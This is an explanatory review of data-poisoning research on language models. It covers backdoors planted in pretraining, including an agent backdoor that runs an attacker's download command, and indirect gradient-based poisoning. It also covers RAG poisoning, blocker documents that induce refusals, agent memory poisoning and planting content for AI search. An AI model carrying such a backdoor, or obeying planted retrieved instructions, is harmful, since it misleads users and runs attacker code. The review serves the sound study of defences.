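The 0.13% estimate depends on some assumptions that favour the attacker. A comment section visible in a saved page may sit behind a spam filter or a moderator, which the scan couldn't detect. The sample came from pages that Common Crawl had already visited, so the estimate leaves out the chance that the next crawl misses the page or arrives after someone has deleted the comment. The estimate is also based only on Dolma 3's filters, and commercial developers may crawl and filter quite differently.

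### Why advertisements failed

Online advertising also lets outsiders put content on other people's pages, usually without the site owner approving each advertisement. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found that almost 93% were empty and none contained text advertisements. An advertising network normally fills a slot only when a visitor's browser runs a small program in the page, and Common Crawl saves pages without running them.

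Some crawlers do run a page's scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages again in a real browser. Most ad slots now filled, but 76% of the ad units appeared in separate frames, which browsers isolate from the surrounding page for security. A crawler that extracts the page's text gets nothing from them. Another 5.6% put text into the page itself, but none of it came from advertisers. It consisted of stray program code and topic suggestions that Google generates for unsold slots.

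The study covered only advertisements that networks place automatically. Sponsored articles are ordinary page text, so they would presumably survive like any other article, but someone at the site has to accept each one, which makes them impractical in large numbers.

### Open campaigns against AI crawlers

Some people poison training data openly, as a protest. The best-known campaign is Poison Fountain, which became public in early January 2026. Its organisers ask website owners to send AI crawlers to a service that generates faulty text and code. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that they regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". They promise a practically endless supply of poisoned data. An unnamed source told *The Register*, a technology news site,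 that some of them work for major US AI companies.

Research on the practicality of data poisoning inspired Poison Fountain, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. That research supports the project's goal less than it might seem to, because the experiments with very small amounts of poison mostly plant one consistent pattern, such as a trigger that always leads to the same behaviour. Poison Fountain generates a different document, with different mistakes, for every request. Its stated aim is to make models worse in general, which is availability poisoning and usually requires poisoning a much larger share of the data.

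In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked several of the claims made for such tools. They collected 2,000 documents from Poison Fountain in August 2026 and had three people examine 322 of them closely. The reviewers found at least one defect in 68% of those, such as broken logic, a misused programming function or an invented fact. One fluent sports report described a game played by a baseball team that doesn't exist.

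Crawlers do pick up some of this material. Zhang and colleagues found 14 Poison Fountain documents in the six Common Crawl snapshots from January to June 2026, all from the developer's website. They also checked one independent website that relayed Poison Fountain's output, and Common Crawl had no record of it. The same snapshots contained 495 different pages from the demo maze run by the developer of the Nepenthes tarpit.

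Whether the material gets through a developer's filters depends mainly on its format. The researchers ran Poison Fountain's code through the published filters of StarCoder2, an open model for programming, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. But StarCoder2's developers collected code from public repositories, not from web pages, so the faulty code would reach those filters only if someone uploaded it to a repository.

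Poison Fountain's text passed less often. Three published sets of filters for web text let through 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of it. Most of the rejections came from a single rule, which requires most of the words on a page to contain a letter. The rule rejected genuine technical documentation even more often, so it was evidently responding to the text's style rather than its errors. In another test, the researchers filled pages with machine-generated babble and varied only the layout, punctuation and similar features. The share that passed one set of filters ranged from zero to 91.9%.

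Zhang and colleagues also looked for the tools' output in FineWeb, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl. The version they searched ends in June 2025, when Nepenthes was already running but Poison Fountain did not yet exist. They found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents from two crawls. The page was nonsense, but FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. This shows that a tarpit's output can reach a released training dataset, though one page among hundreds of millions is very unlikely to affect a model.

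AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit poisoning group with 46,000 followers and reports that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to repeat the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The incident is weak evidence about training because search summaries normally rely on retrieval.

The evidence on training covers only the corpus. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the output they collected, and their results do not show whether Poison Fountain has made any language model worse.

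## How much poisoned text does it take to change a trained model?

Researchers measure the effect of poisoned text by mixing a known amount of it into a training set, training a model on the mixture and comparing that model with one trained on clean data. Training is expensive, so they use small models. Those trained from scratch in the studies below have between 65 million and 13 billion parameters.

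Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker has to control a certain share of the training data. In *Persistent pre-training poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, Yiming Zhang, Javier Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of it. If the share is what matters, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text. A common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla-optimal training, is 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters gets 260 billion tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1% of that would have to supply 260 million tokens, roughly the length of 2,000 novels.

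### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The researchers trained models of all four sizes on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and additional models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They repeated every combination three times with different random seeds.

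The backdoor made a model write gibberish when the trigger appeared. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish because they could test for it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions.

They measured it by *perplexity*, which is high when a text is hard to predict. For a text of n tokens,

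perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the two results. A rise of more than 50 already meant visibly damaged text.

With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size tested. The last column of the table comes from the curves in Anthropic's summary of the study, which it ran with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

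| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor both the smallest model and the largest, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. A hundred documents were not enough at any size. The training curves suggest that this is because the backdoor appeared only after a model had processed somewhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, so a run with 100 ended too soon. With 500 documents, the backdoor appeared earlier in training but ended up about as strong as with 250. The number needed is only "near-constant", since the smallest model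 had to process somewhat more poisoned documents than the others before the backdoor appeared.

One plausible explanation is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so it does little to weaken the link that poisoned documents strengthen between the trigger and the gibberish. Larger models also learn more from each example, as Souly and colleagues point out, which would offset some of the dilution.

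The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted were so much shorter that 250 of them would contain only about 3% as much poisoned text. The 250-document experiment doesn't show whether such short documents would work as well.

### Rate, density and later clean training

Training a model from scratch for every test would have cost too much, so Souly and colleagues ran further experiments by resuming training from published checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Checkpoints are copies that the model's developers saved at different points in training. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German, and the attack success rate was the share of triggered outputs that switched.

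In experiments that varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, attacks had similar success rates on models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the share.

A model reads its training data in batches and adjusts its parameters once per batch. Souly and colleagues poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples in a batch, and inserted such batches at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The spacing of the batches mattered little, but the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data, and each batch produces only one adjustment regardless of how many poisoned examples it contains. An outsider's poisoned documents would normally be scattered across many batches, so the attack would need fewer of them than if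 they were concentrated in a few.

The amount of earlier clean training made no clear difference either. The researchers fed fully poisoned batches to checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and near the end. Four batches gave a high success rate at all three checkpoints. With 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250. The number an attacker needs therefore depends on the behaviour and on how the poison is spread, though hardly on the amount of clean data.

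Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly. Its success rate started near 100%, and after at least 1,700 clean steps it had fallen by an amount that depended on how the researchers had arranged the poison. They compared only three arrangements and drew no rule from them. Clean training also helped the attacker by making testers less likely to find the backdoor by accident. Phrases that merely resembled the trigger sometimes set off the switch to German at first, but mostly stopped doing so after more clean training. A poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on each of eight standard benchmarks.

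The same pattern appeared in *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, to answer harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. They fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the number of examples in the dataset and β the number of poisoned ones. For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in one of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact form means little. They saw similar behaviour when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made it switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

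### False claims without a trigger

The false advice to replace a gas cylinder every ten years doesn't depend on a trigger phrase, and other pages contradict it by giving the correct interval. A result about rare trigger phrases may therefore not apply to claims like this.

Graf and colleagues wrote short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, for three pairs of rivals. For each pair, they added 40 of these texts to the training data, repeating them to reach a set share of the tokens, and kept 20 others for testing. In the test, they took an answer that praised the favoured company, made a copy with the two names swapped, and checked which version the model gave the higher probability. A model with no bias towards either company would score about 50%.

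They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. Then they gave each model *instruction tuning*, a form of post-training in which it learns to imitate good answers, using only clean examples. These are the scores of the largest model when the poison took the form of a chat transcript:

| Poisoned share of pretraining tokens | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
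|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

At the highest rate, the poison moved the pretrained model by 19.0 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after instruction tuning. The test used 60 question-and-answer pairs across the three rivalries, so a 2.6-point difference could easily be chance. The shift after tuning also doesn't grow steadily with the amount of poison.

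The results after pretraining fit the idea that the number of poisoned tokens matters more than their share of the training data. A poisoning rate of 0.01% gave the 65-million-parameter model about 260,000 poisoned tokens and moved its score by 9.5 points. A rate of 0.001% gave the 709-million-parameter model about 284,000 and moved its score by 11.1 points, although its training data contained eleven times as much text. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size, but it suggests that ordinary text about Boeing and Airbus did not dilute the poison much.

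False medical claims can also change a model's output without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted medical misinformation in a popular training dataset, where it made up 0.001% of the training tokens. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8% on prompts designed to provoke them, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same.

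The misinformation presumably made up much more than 0.001% of the models' medical training text, because medicine is a small part of a general training set. The same reasoning would apply to a false servicing interval for the gas cylinders in life jackets, because there are few other pages on gas cylinders.

### What survives post-training

People normally use a model after post-training, so a backdoor that disappears at that stage does them little harm. The evidence on whether backdoors survive post-training is mixed.

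Souly and colleagues tried to remove their language-switching backdoor by training the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. In Pythia, 2,000 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose backdoor came from fine-tuning, about 100 brought it below 30%. This was an easy case for the defender, because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't choose examples that oppose it so directly, although ordinary safety training does oppose some behaviours an attacker is likely to plant, such as answering harmful requests.

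The same paper summarises two earlier studies. Yiming Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish survived two kinds of post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, while one that makes it answer harmful requests mostly did not. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), found that backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models, but they planted these backdoors by fine-tuning a model that was already trained.

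In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor from pretraining to a working *agent*, a model that acts on a computer instead of only writing replies. Their agent acted by writing commands, and the planted behaviour was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

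Models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were pretrained on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, was poisoned. Post-training used only clean data and had three stages: example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and command-line tasks with a reward.

The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a support ticket. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, so a user at that company could set it off by mentioning one of their own folders.

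The researchers drew 32 responses to each test prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one response contained the attacker's command. They chose this measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The table also gives the success rate for a single response. All figures are averages over three training runs, measured after the last stage of post-training.

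| Parameters | File path, at least once in 32 | File path, single response | Unusual characters, at least once in 32 | Unusual characters, single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The two ways of counting give very different impressions. For the unusual characters, the largest model produced the command in 1.8% of responses. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance each time, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 would be

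1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 0.44

or 44%. The real figure was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated in a small group of prompts that set off the backdoor repeatedly. Most prompts never did.

Results also varied widely between training runs. With the file-path trigger, the attack on the 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 24.4% of prompts in one run and 83.5% in another. At 4 billion parameters the range was narrower, from 87.9% to 96.7%.

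For the file-path trigger, post-training made the backdoor usable instead of removing it. The largest model's average was 30.2% after pretraining, before it had been trained on the format of a conversation with a user. The average rose to 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, then hardly changed. Paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents worked as well as those that had.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and they handled ordinary command-line tasks about as well. Without the trigger, they produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of responses, while clean models never produced it.

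The wording of the poison made a large difference. Some of the poisoned documents were *demonstrations*, sample conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others were *declarations*, which stated in ordinary prose, such as a changelog or forum answer, that the command belonged with the trigger. The figures in the table are for declarations. Demonstrations reached only 3.2% with the file-path trigger at 4 billion parameters, and 0.0% with the unusual characters. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a habit of replying from demonstrations, which later training on clean conversations overwrites, while it learns something it treats as a fact from declarations.

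They also tried less poison, using the unusual characters and one training run for each amount. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the backdoor worked on 20.0% of prompts. With 0.01% poisoned, it worked on 0.8%, and with 0.0005% (2,500 documents), it worked on 1.4%, or about 14 of roughly 1,000 test prompts. The backdoor was very weak but had not vanished, and the increase from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably noise.

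### Poison that never mentions its target

In all of these experiments, the poisoned documents contained the behaviour the attacker wanted. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Winter Soldier* that this isn't necessary. They used a method they call *indirect data poisoning* to teach models a secret answer to a secret prompt without including the two together anywhere in the training data.

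For each piece of text, the training software calculates a *gradient*, a list of numbers that determines how to adjust the parameters so that the model predicts that text better. Bouaziz and colleagues calculated the gradient that the secret prompt and answer would have produced, then searched for other text with a gradient in nearly the same direction, as measured by cosine similarity. Training on that text moves the model towards the secret answer.

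In one test they trained a model with 360 million parameters. Poisoned text made up 0.003% of its training tokens and was meant to teach four secret answers of one token each. A secret counted as learned if its token was among the model's 20 most likely predictions, out of a vocabulary of 49,136. The probability of that happening by luck for all four is

(20 / 49,136)⁴ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴

The researchers reported chance probabilities of about this size. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and longer secret answers, the chance probability was below 10⁻⁵⁵, with less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned. Benchmark scores did not change significantly.

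Such tiny probabilities show that the poison worked, but they are weak evidence of how strong its effect was. A token can be among the 20 most likely predictions and still hardly ever appear in the model's output. Planting the secret text directly worked better. The indirect method also requires knowledge of the model's architecture and of how it splits text into tokens, which an outsider may not have for a commercial model.

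Bouaziz and colleagues developed the technique to help dataset owners find out whether somebody has trained a model on their data. The technique also means that a defender who searches a corpus for the unwanted behaviour can miss the documents that cause it.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies seem to contradict one another about model size, partly because they held different things constant as the models grew.

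| Study | Clean text | Poisoned text | Effect in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Grew with the model | Stayed the same | About the same after pretraining |
| Graf and colleagues | Grew with the model | Grew with the model | About the same after pretraining at the highest rate, weaker after instruction tuning |
| Hu and colleagues | Stayed the same | Stayed the same | Stronger after post-training |

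This does not explain why the findings on post-training conflict. Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on 20 times as much poison as their smallest, yet it retained less of the effect. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the largest model retained the most.

Differences between the planted behaviours probably explain some of the gap. A preference for Boeing affects answers to common questions, and instruction tuning changes how a model answers questions. Clean post-training data rarely or never contains a backdoor's trigger, so it does less to weaken the backdoor. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Hu and colleagues' demonstration documents used the same triggers and mostly failed.

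The documents also differed in variety. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts many times, while Hu and colleagues had a language model write declarations on 10,000 topics in 50 styles. Varied documents may teach a rule that carries over better to new situations. The format of a short text can also matter. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels that marked question and answer, their largest model shifted by 18.2 points after pretraining, but no effect remained after instruction tuning.

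The result also depends on how success is measured. Counting a prompt if at least one of its 32 responses shows the backdoor reveals a weak backdoor that a comparison of average preferences may hide. At 4 billion parameters, the backdoor with unusual characters appears in about one prompt in ten by the first measure and in fewer than one response in 50 by the second. Both figures are correct, and which is more useful depends on how many chances the attacker gets.

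The main results for agents also required about 100 million poisoned tokens, over 200 times the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. With 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the agent backdoor barely worked. Together, the two results don't show that 250 web pages can take over an agent. Hu and colleagues write that Souly and colleagues showed that the backdoor survives post-training, but Souly and colleagues state that they did not test realistic post-training, and their simplified test largely removed the backdoor.

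### Frontier models

None of these studies pretrained a model with more than 13 billion parameters, and the largest model that Hu and colleagues put through full post-training had 4 billion. They expect the most advanced commercial models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable. The trend in their results supports that, but Graf and colleagues' results after instruction tuning suggest that larger models are less vulnerable, and neither trend covers models as large as the commercial ones.

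Developers also train on much more text than the Chinchilla rule suggests. In Olmo 3's pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, the 250 documents would make up 0.000007%, a share more than 20 times smaller than in Souly and colleagues' largest model. Souly and colleagues trained beyond the Chinchilla amount only with their two smaller model sizes, and only up to double. Hu and colleagues add that nobody knows how midtraining, when developers concentrate on selected high-quality data, affects poisoning. Midtraining might weaken the backdoor if that data is clean, but if a poisoned document gets selected, the model may see it more often.

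Evidence on more complicated behaviour is also limited. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to poison a model into writing insecure code or bypassing its safety training than into producing gibberish. Hu and colleagues' agents reproduced one fixed command. Their experiments don't show whether poisoned pretraining data can teach a coding agent to add a different, subtle flaw to each project, which an attacker might prefer.

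Cost is the main obstacle to answering these questions. Pretraining one of the 4-billion-parameter models took 4.5 days on 16 Nvidia H200 chips, and a controlled experiment needs several such models, both clean and poisoned. Only a few companies could afford to train a deliberately poisoned model at commercial scale.

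## How can a few planted documents change a retrieval system's answers?

A retrieval system gives the model only the top k passages for each question, so an attacker can change an answer by getting a few false passages into that group. When k is 5, a false passage gets in by outscoring the one in fifth place. Most of the other passages in the store are about other subjects and score too low to compete.

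In the experiments described below, researchers plant one to ten passages per question, whereas Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents for a backdoor. This comparison slightly understates the reach of training attacks, because each set of planted passages affects one question and its close variants, while a backdoor works in any prompt that contains the trigger.

### Two conditions for a planted passage

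Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that a planted passage has to meet. The *retrieval condition* is that the passage scores high enough against the question to enter the top k. The *generation condition* is that the model gives the attacker's answer when it reads the question with that passage alone. A passage that meets the second condition may still fail when the model reads it beside correct ones, but it has a good chance. For a single planted passage,

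P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(steers the answer, if retrieved)

A planted passage must be retrieved and must also lead the model to the attacker's answer, and it can easily do one without the other. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. When Zou and colleagues planted five copies of each question, the copies filled all five retrieval places, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 3% of the questions. When they planted five false statements without the question, the statements filled 48% of the places and the model gave the attacker's answer to 69% of the questions. Putting the question in front of each false statement raised these figures to 96% and 97%.

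Those figures come from Natural Questions, a standard set of questions that people typed into Google. On HotpotQA, another standard set, the false statements took 99% of the places on their own and succeeded every time. This is probably because HotpotQA's questions name specific people and works, and a statement that answers one would repeat those names anyway.

Suppose a customer asks the sailing shop's assistant how often to replace a gas cylinder, and an attacker has planted five passages in the assistant's document store. The scores in this table are invented.

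| Passage | Interval it gives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Planted passage 1 | Ten years | 0.88 |
| Manufacturer's manual | Three years | 0.86 |
| Planted passage 2 | Ten years | 0.84 |
| Sailing club's page | Three years | 0.82 |
| Planted passage 3 | Ten years | 0.80 |
| Shop's list of common questions | Three years | 0.78 |
| Planted passage 4 | Ten years | 0.75 |
| Magazine review | None | 0.73 |
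| Planted passage 5 | Ten years | 0.71 |
| Forum post | Three years | 0.69 |

Before the attack, the forum post ranked fifth with a score of 0.69. Every planted passage scores higher, but they also compete with one another for places. With k set to 5, the model receives planted passages 1, 2 and 3, the manual and the club's page. If the attacker had planted only passage 1, it would have replaced the forum post, and the model would have received one false interval, three correct ones and the review.

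Zou and colleagues measured how often the model gave the false answer on Natural Questions when they varied the number of planted passages among the five it read:

| Planted passages among the five | Attacker's answer appears |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 5 | 100% |

At these rates, the attack on the shop would succeed 84% of the time with all five planted passages in the store and 48% of the time with only the first. It might succeed less often in practice, because the shop's honest passages mostly state the correct interval, while those in the experiment did not always contain the answer. Raising k to 10 would retrieve all five planted passages, but also all five honest ones. Zou and colleagues found that success fell as k rose above the number of planted passages.

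### PoisonedRAG and its retests

In their main experiment, Zou and colleagues used 100 questions from each of three question sets, whose stores held 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages. For each question, GPT-4 made up a false answer and wrote five short passages to support it. The simulated attacker could not read the store, query the answering model or find out which retriever the system used. When Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers, the false answer appeared for 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. Across eight models, the rate ranged from 88% to 99%.

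Five passages are about 0.0002% of the smallest store, and a larger store offered no protection. With 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded on 94% to 100% of the questions. Rewording the questions reduced the success rate only a little, to between 79% and 93%.

The researchers counted the attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply. They therefore counted a GPT-4 reply that credited John Williams with the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe", but Andrew Lloyd Webber in ours. When the researchers read the replies themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

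Later studies report lower success rates for the same attack. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports 62% and 64% for the attack's two versions on Natural Questions. That study used a language model to judge the answers instead of searching for matching text, but this probably explains only part of the gap, since Zou and colleagues' rates fell by at most eight points when they read the replies themselves.

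*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) makes a more basic criticism, that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted passages outnumber those with the correct answer among the passages retrieved. This fits the drop in success at higher k. The planted passages can still be a small minority of everything the model reads. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, planted five passages per question and had GPT-3.5 Turbo read 50. At most a tenth of what it read was planted, yet the false answer appeared for 67%, 87% and 64% of the questions in the three sets. Most of the other passages presumably did not answer the question, so they did little to contradict the false ones.

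An attacker who can plant only one passage has to give the model a reason to prefer it to the correct ones. *ToxicRAG* (2026) uses the example of who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The correct answer is Greg Wise, but the attacker wants the model to answer Hugh Grant, who was also in the film. The planted document can describe an invented reclassification of archive records and name film-history institutions as support, so that the correct passages look out of date.

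Newer models remain vulnerable, though the original attack is now easy to stop. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that PoisonedRAG and two similar attacks succeeded on fewer than 12% of questions if the system discarded retrieved passages that closely matched the question's wording. The researchers then designed passages that leave out the question and mix the false claim with ordinary text. They planted ten per question and tested them against seven defences. On HotpotQA, the attacker's answer appeared in 61.8% of cases on average with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Both are the smaller, cheaper kind of model that companies often use for such systems, so the result is weaker evidence about the most capable models.

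The attack's success also depends on the retriever. Kumar and colleagues planted false rewrites of correct passages, which had almost no effect on a system that ranked passages by shared words instead of embeddings. The attack never succeeded with up to 20% of the material poisoned, and at 30% it succeeded 1.1% of the time. But the rewrites were not designed to rank highly. Passages that repeat the question, as in PoisonedRAG, would presumably rank well in a word-based search too.

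Most of these experiments involve one attacker at a time. In practice, several companies might each plant passages recommending their own life jacket. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested attacks against one another and found that many attacks that work well alone are much less effective when they have rivals. The customer may still get an answer planted by one of the other attackers.

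### Blocker documents

An attacker can also plant a passage to cause a refusal instead of a false answer. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that one blocker document can make a system decline a question it answered before. They suggest that a business owner might use one to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries. Unlike a false answer, a refusal contains no claim for the reader to check.

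A blocker has to meet the same two conditions. Shafran and colleagues put the question at the start to get the document retrieved. They built the rest by changing one word at a time, checking the system's reply after each change and keeping the changes that brought the reply closer to a refusal. This took about 160 rounds on average. They aimed for refusals on the grounds that the system lacked information, or that an answer might be harmful or false.

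One study tested blockers, documents each planted to stop a system from answering a particular question, on six open models. It used 100 questions from each of two sets, and the retriever selected five passages per question. The retriever picked the blocker for its own question over 97% of the time and never for any other question. After the attack, the systems failed to answer between 28% and 73% of the questions they had answered before, depending on the model, the retriever and the type of refusal. The other four passages were genuine, so the blocker didn't need to outnumber them.

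The attack requires a lot of access. The attacker has to know the exact wording of the question, query the system repeatedly and edit the document between attempts. A blocker built against one model rarely worked on another, with success rates of 19% or less among the six models. Blockers built directly against GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash blocked 10%, 30% and 30% of questions respectively, but the researchers tried only ten questions.

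A simpler blocker document contains an instruction to ignore the other passages and refuse to answer. This worked on up to 90% of questions, but it depends on the model following instructions in retrieved text, which developers now try to prevent.

Shafran and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on a safety benchmark tended to be easier to block. They suggest that models score higher on such benchmarks partly because they decline to answer more often, a tendency that blocker documents exploit. Making a model more cautious may therefore make this attack easier.

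### Poisoned memory

An agent may also have a *memory*, where it saves notes on past tasks, the user's preferences and facts it has found. It retrieves these notes in later sessions much as a RAG system retrieves documents. Bin Munir and colleagues list memory poisoning among the attacks that followed PoisonedRAG.

The attacker may not need write access to the memory, because the agent does the writing. Suppose the sailing shop's agent reads the altered club page while preparing a service plan and saves the note "replace gas cylinders every ten years". If the note does not record its source, the agent cannot later trace the claim to a stranger's edit. It may then base a maintenance schedule on the note and save that too, creating a second record that supports the first.

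The agent saves the false note once but can consult it many times, so even a note it usually ignores is likely to cause harm eventually. If the note has a 5% chance of causing an error in each job, and the jobs are independent, the chance of at least one error in 40 jobs is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

A false claim from an agent's early searches can also influence the rest of the same task. A *deep-research agent* runs many web searches for one question and writes a report with citations. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) explains that three open agents of this kind save their interim findings in a local store and write the report from it.

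But more searching can also turn up correct information. Zou and colleagues tested an agent that could search a poisoned document store several times before answering. It gave the attacker's answer to 72%, 58% and 52% of the questions in the three sets, well below the rates for a system that searches once. The test used an ordinary document store, not a memory that the agent had written itself.

### Planting passages on the open web

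The laboratory studies mostly put the false passages straight into the document store, as an employee or supplier with access to a company's documents realistically could. On the open web, a search engine selects which pages the model receives. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) therefore assumes an attacker who can publish web pages but cannot change the search engine's ranking or control authoritative sites such as government pages and Wikipedia.

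Zhang and colleagues avoid the ranking problem by assuming that the attacker adds text to a page that search engines already return. They gave deep-research agents 176 questions on 11 topics and found that the agents repeatedly retrieved the same pages. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. Sites with user-written content, such as Reddit, made up 17% to 23% of the addresses that the three open agents retrieved.

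The researchers then simulated an attack by altering search results on their way to the agent, without changing any real page. They added as few as 13 words to the short summary that a search engine shows for one page, to promote something of their choice. In one example, an agent recommended a Mexican restaurant near Austin that does not exist. When the altered summary reached the agent, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the planted name. It reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs, so a rough overall rate is between

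0.57 × 0.38 ≈ 0.22 and 0.76 × 0.51 ≈ 0.39

or 22% to 39%. When the agent read a whole Reddit thread instead of a summary, the planted text was at most 4% of the thread, but 30% to 53% of the reports still mentioned the name. In a separate test with 460 questions about food supplements, altering one page led the agents to recommend a made-up compound 10% of the time.

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) examined 17,211 citations from ten live AI search platforms, including ChatGPT, Google AI and Perplexity. They found that each platform repeatedly cited certain websites. On the platform where citations were most concentrated, 20 sites received 70.8% of them. Many of the frequently cited sites let anyone publish. Of 22 publishing platforms the researchers tried, 15 had low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting.

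They then published posts about a concept they had invented, and eight of the ten AI search platforms cited the posts within a week. The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. In tests on other subjects with little competition, one article on a site that a platform already favoured had more effect on citations than over 20 posts elsewhere. Forty posts on the researchers' own blog got no citations in a week.

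Companies already sell this service as *generative engine optimisation*, the practice of getting a client's material into AI-generated answers. Liu and colleagues paid one vendor $14 to promote another invented subject. The vendor published 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes, and an AI search platform cited one of the posts within an hour. This single purchase shows that such a service can work, but not how often it does.

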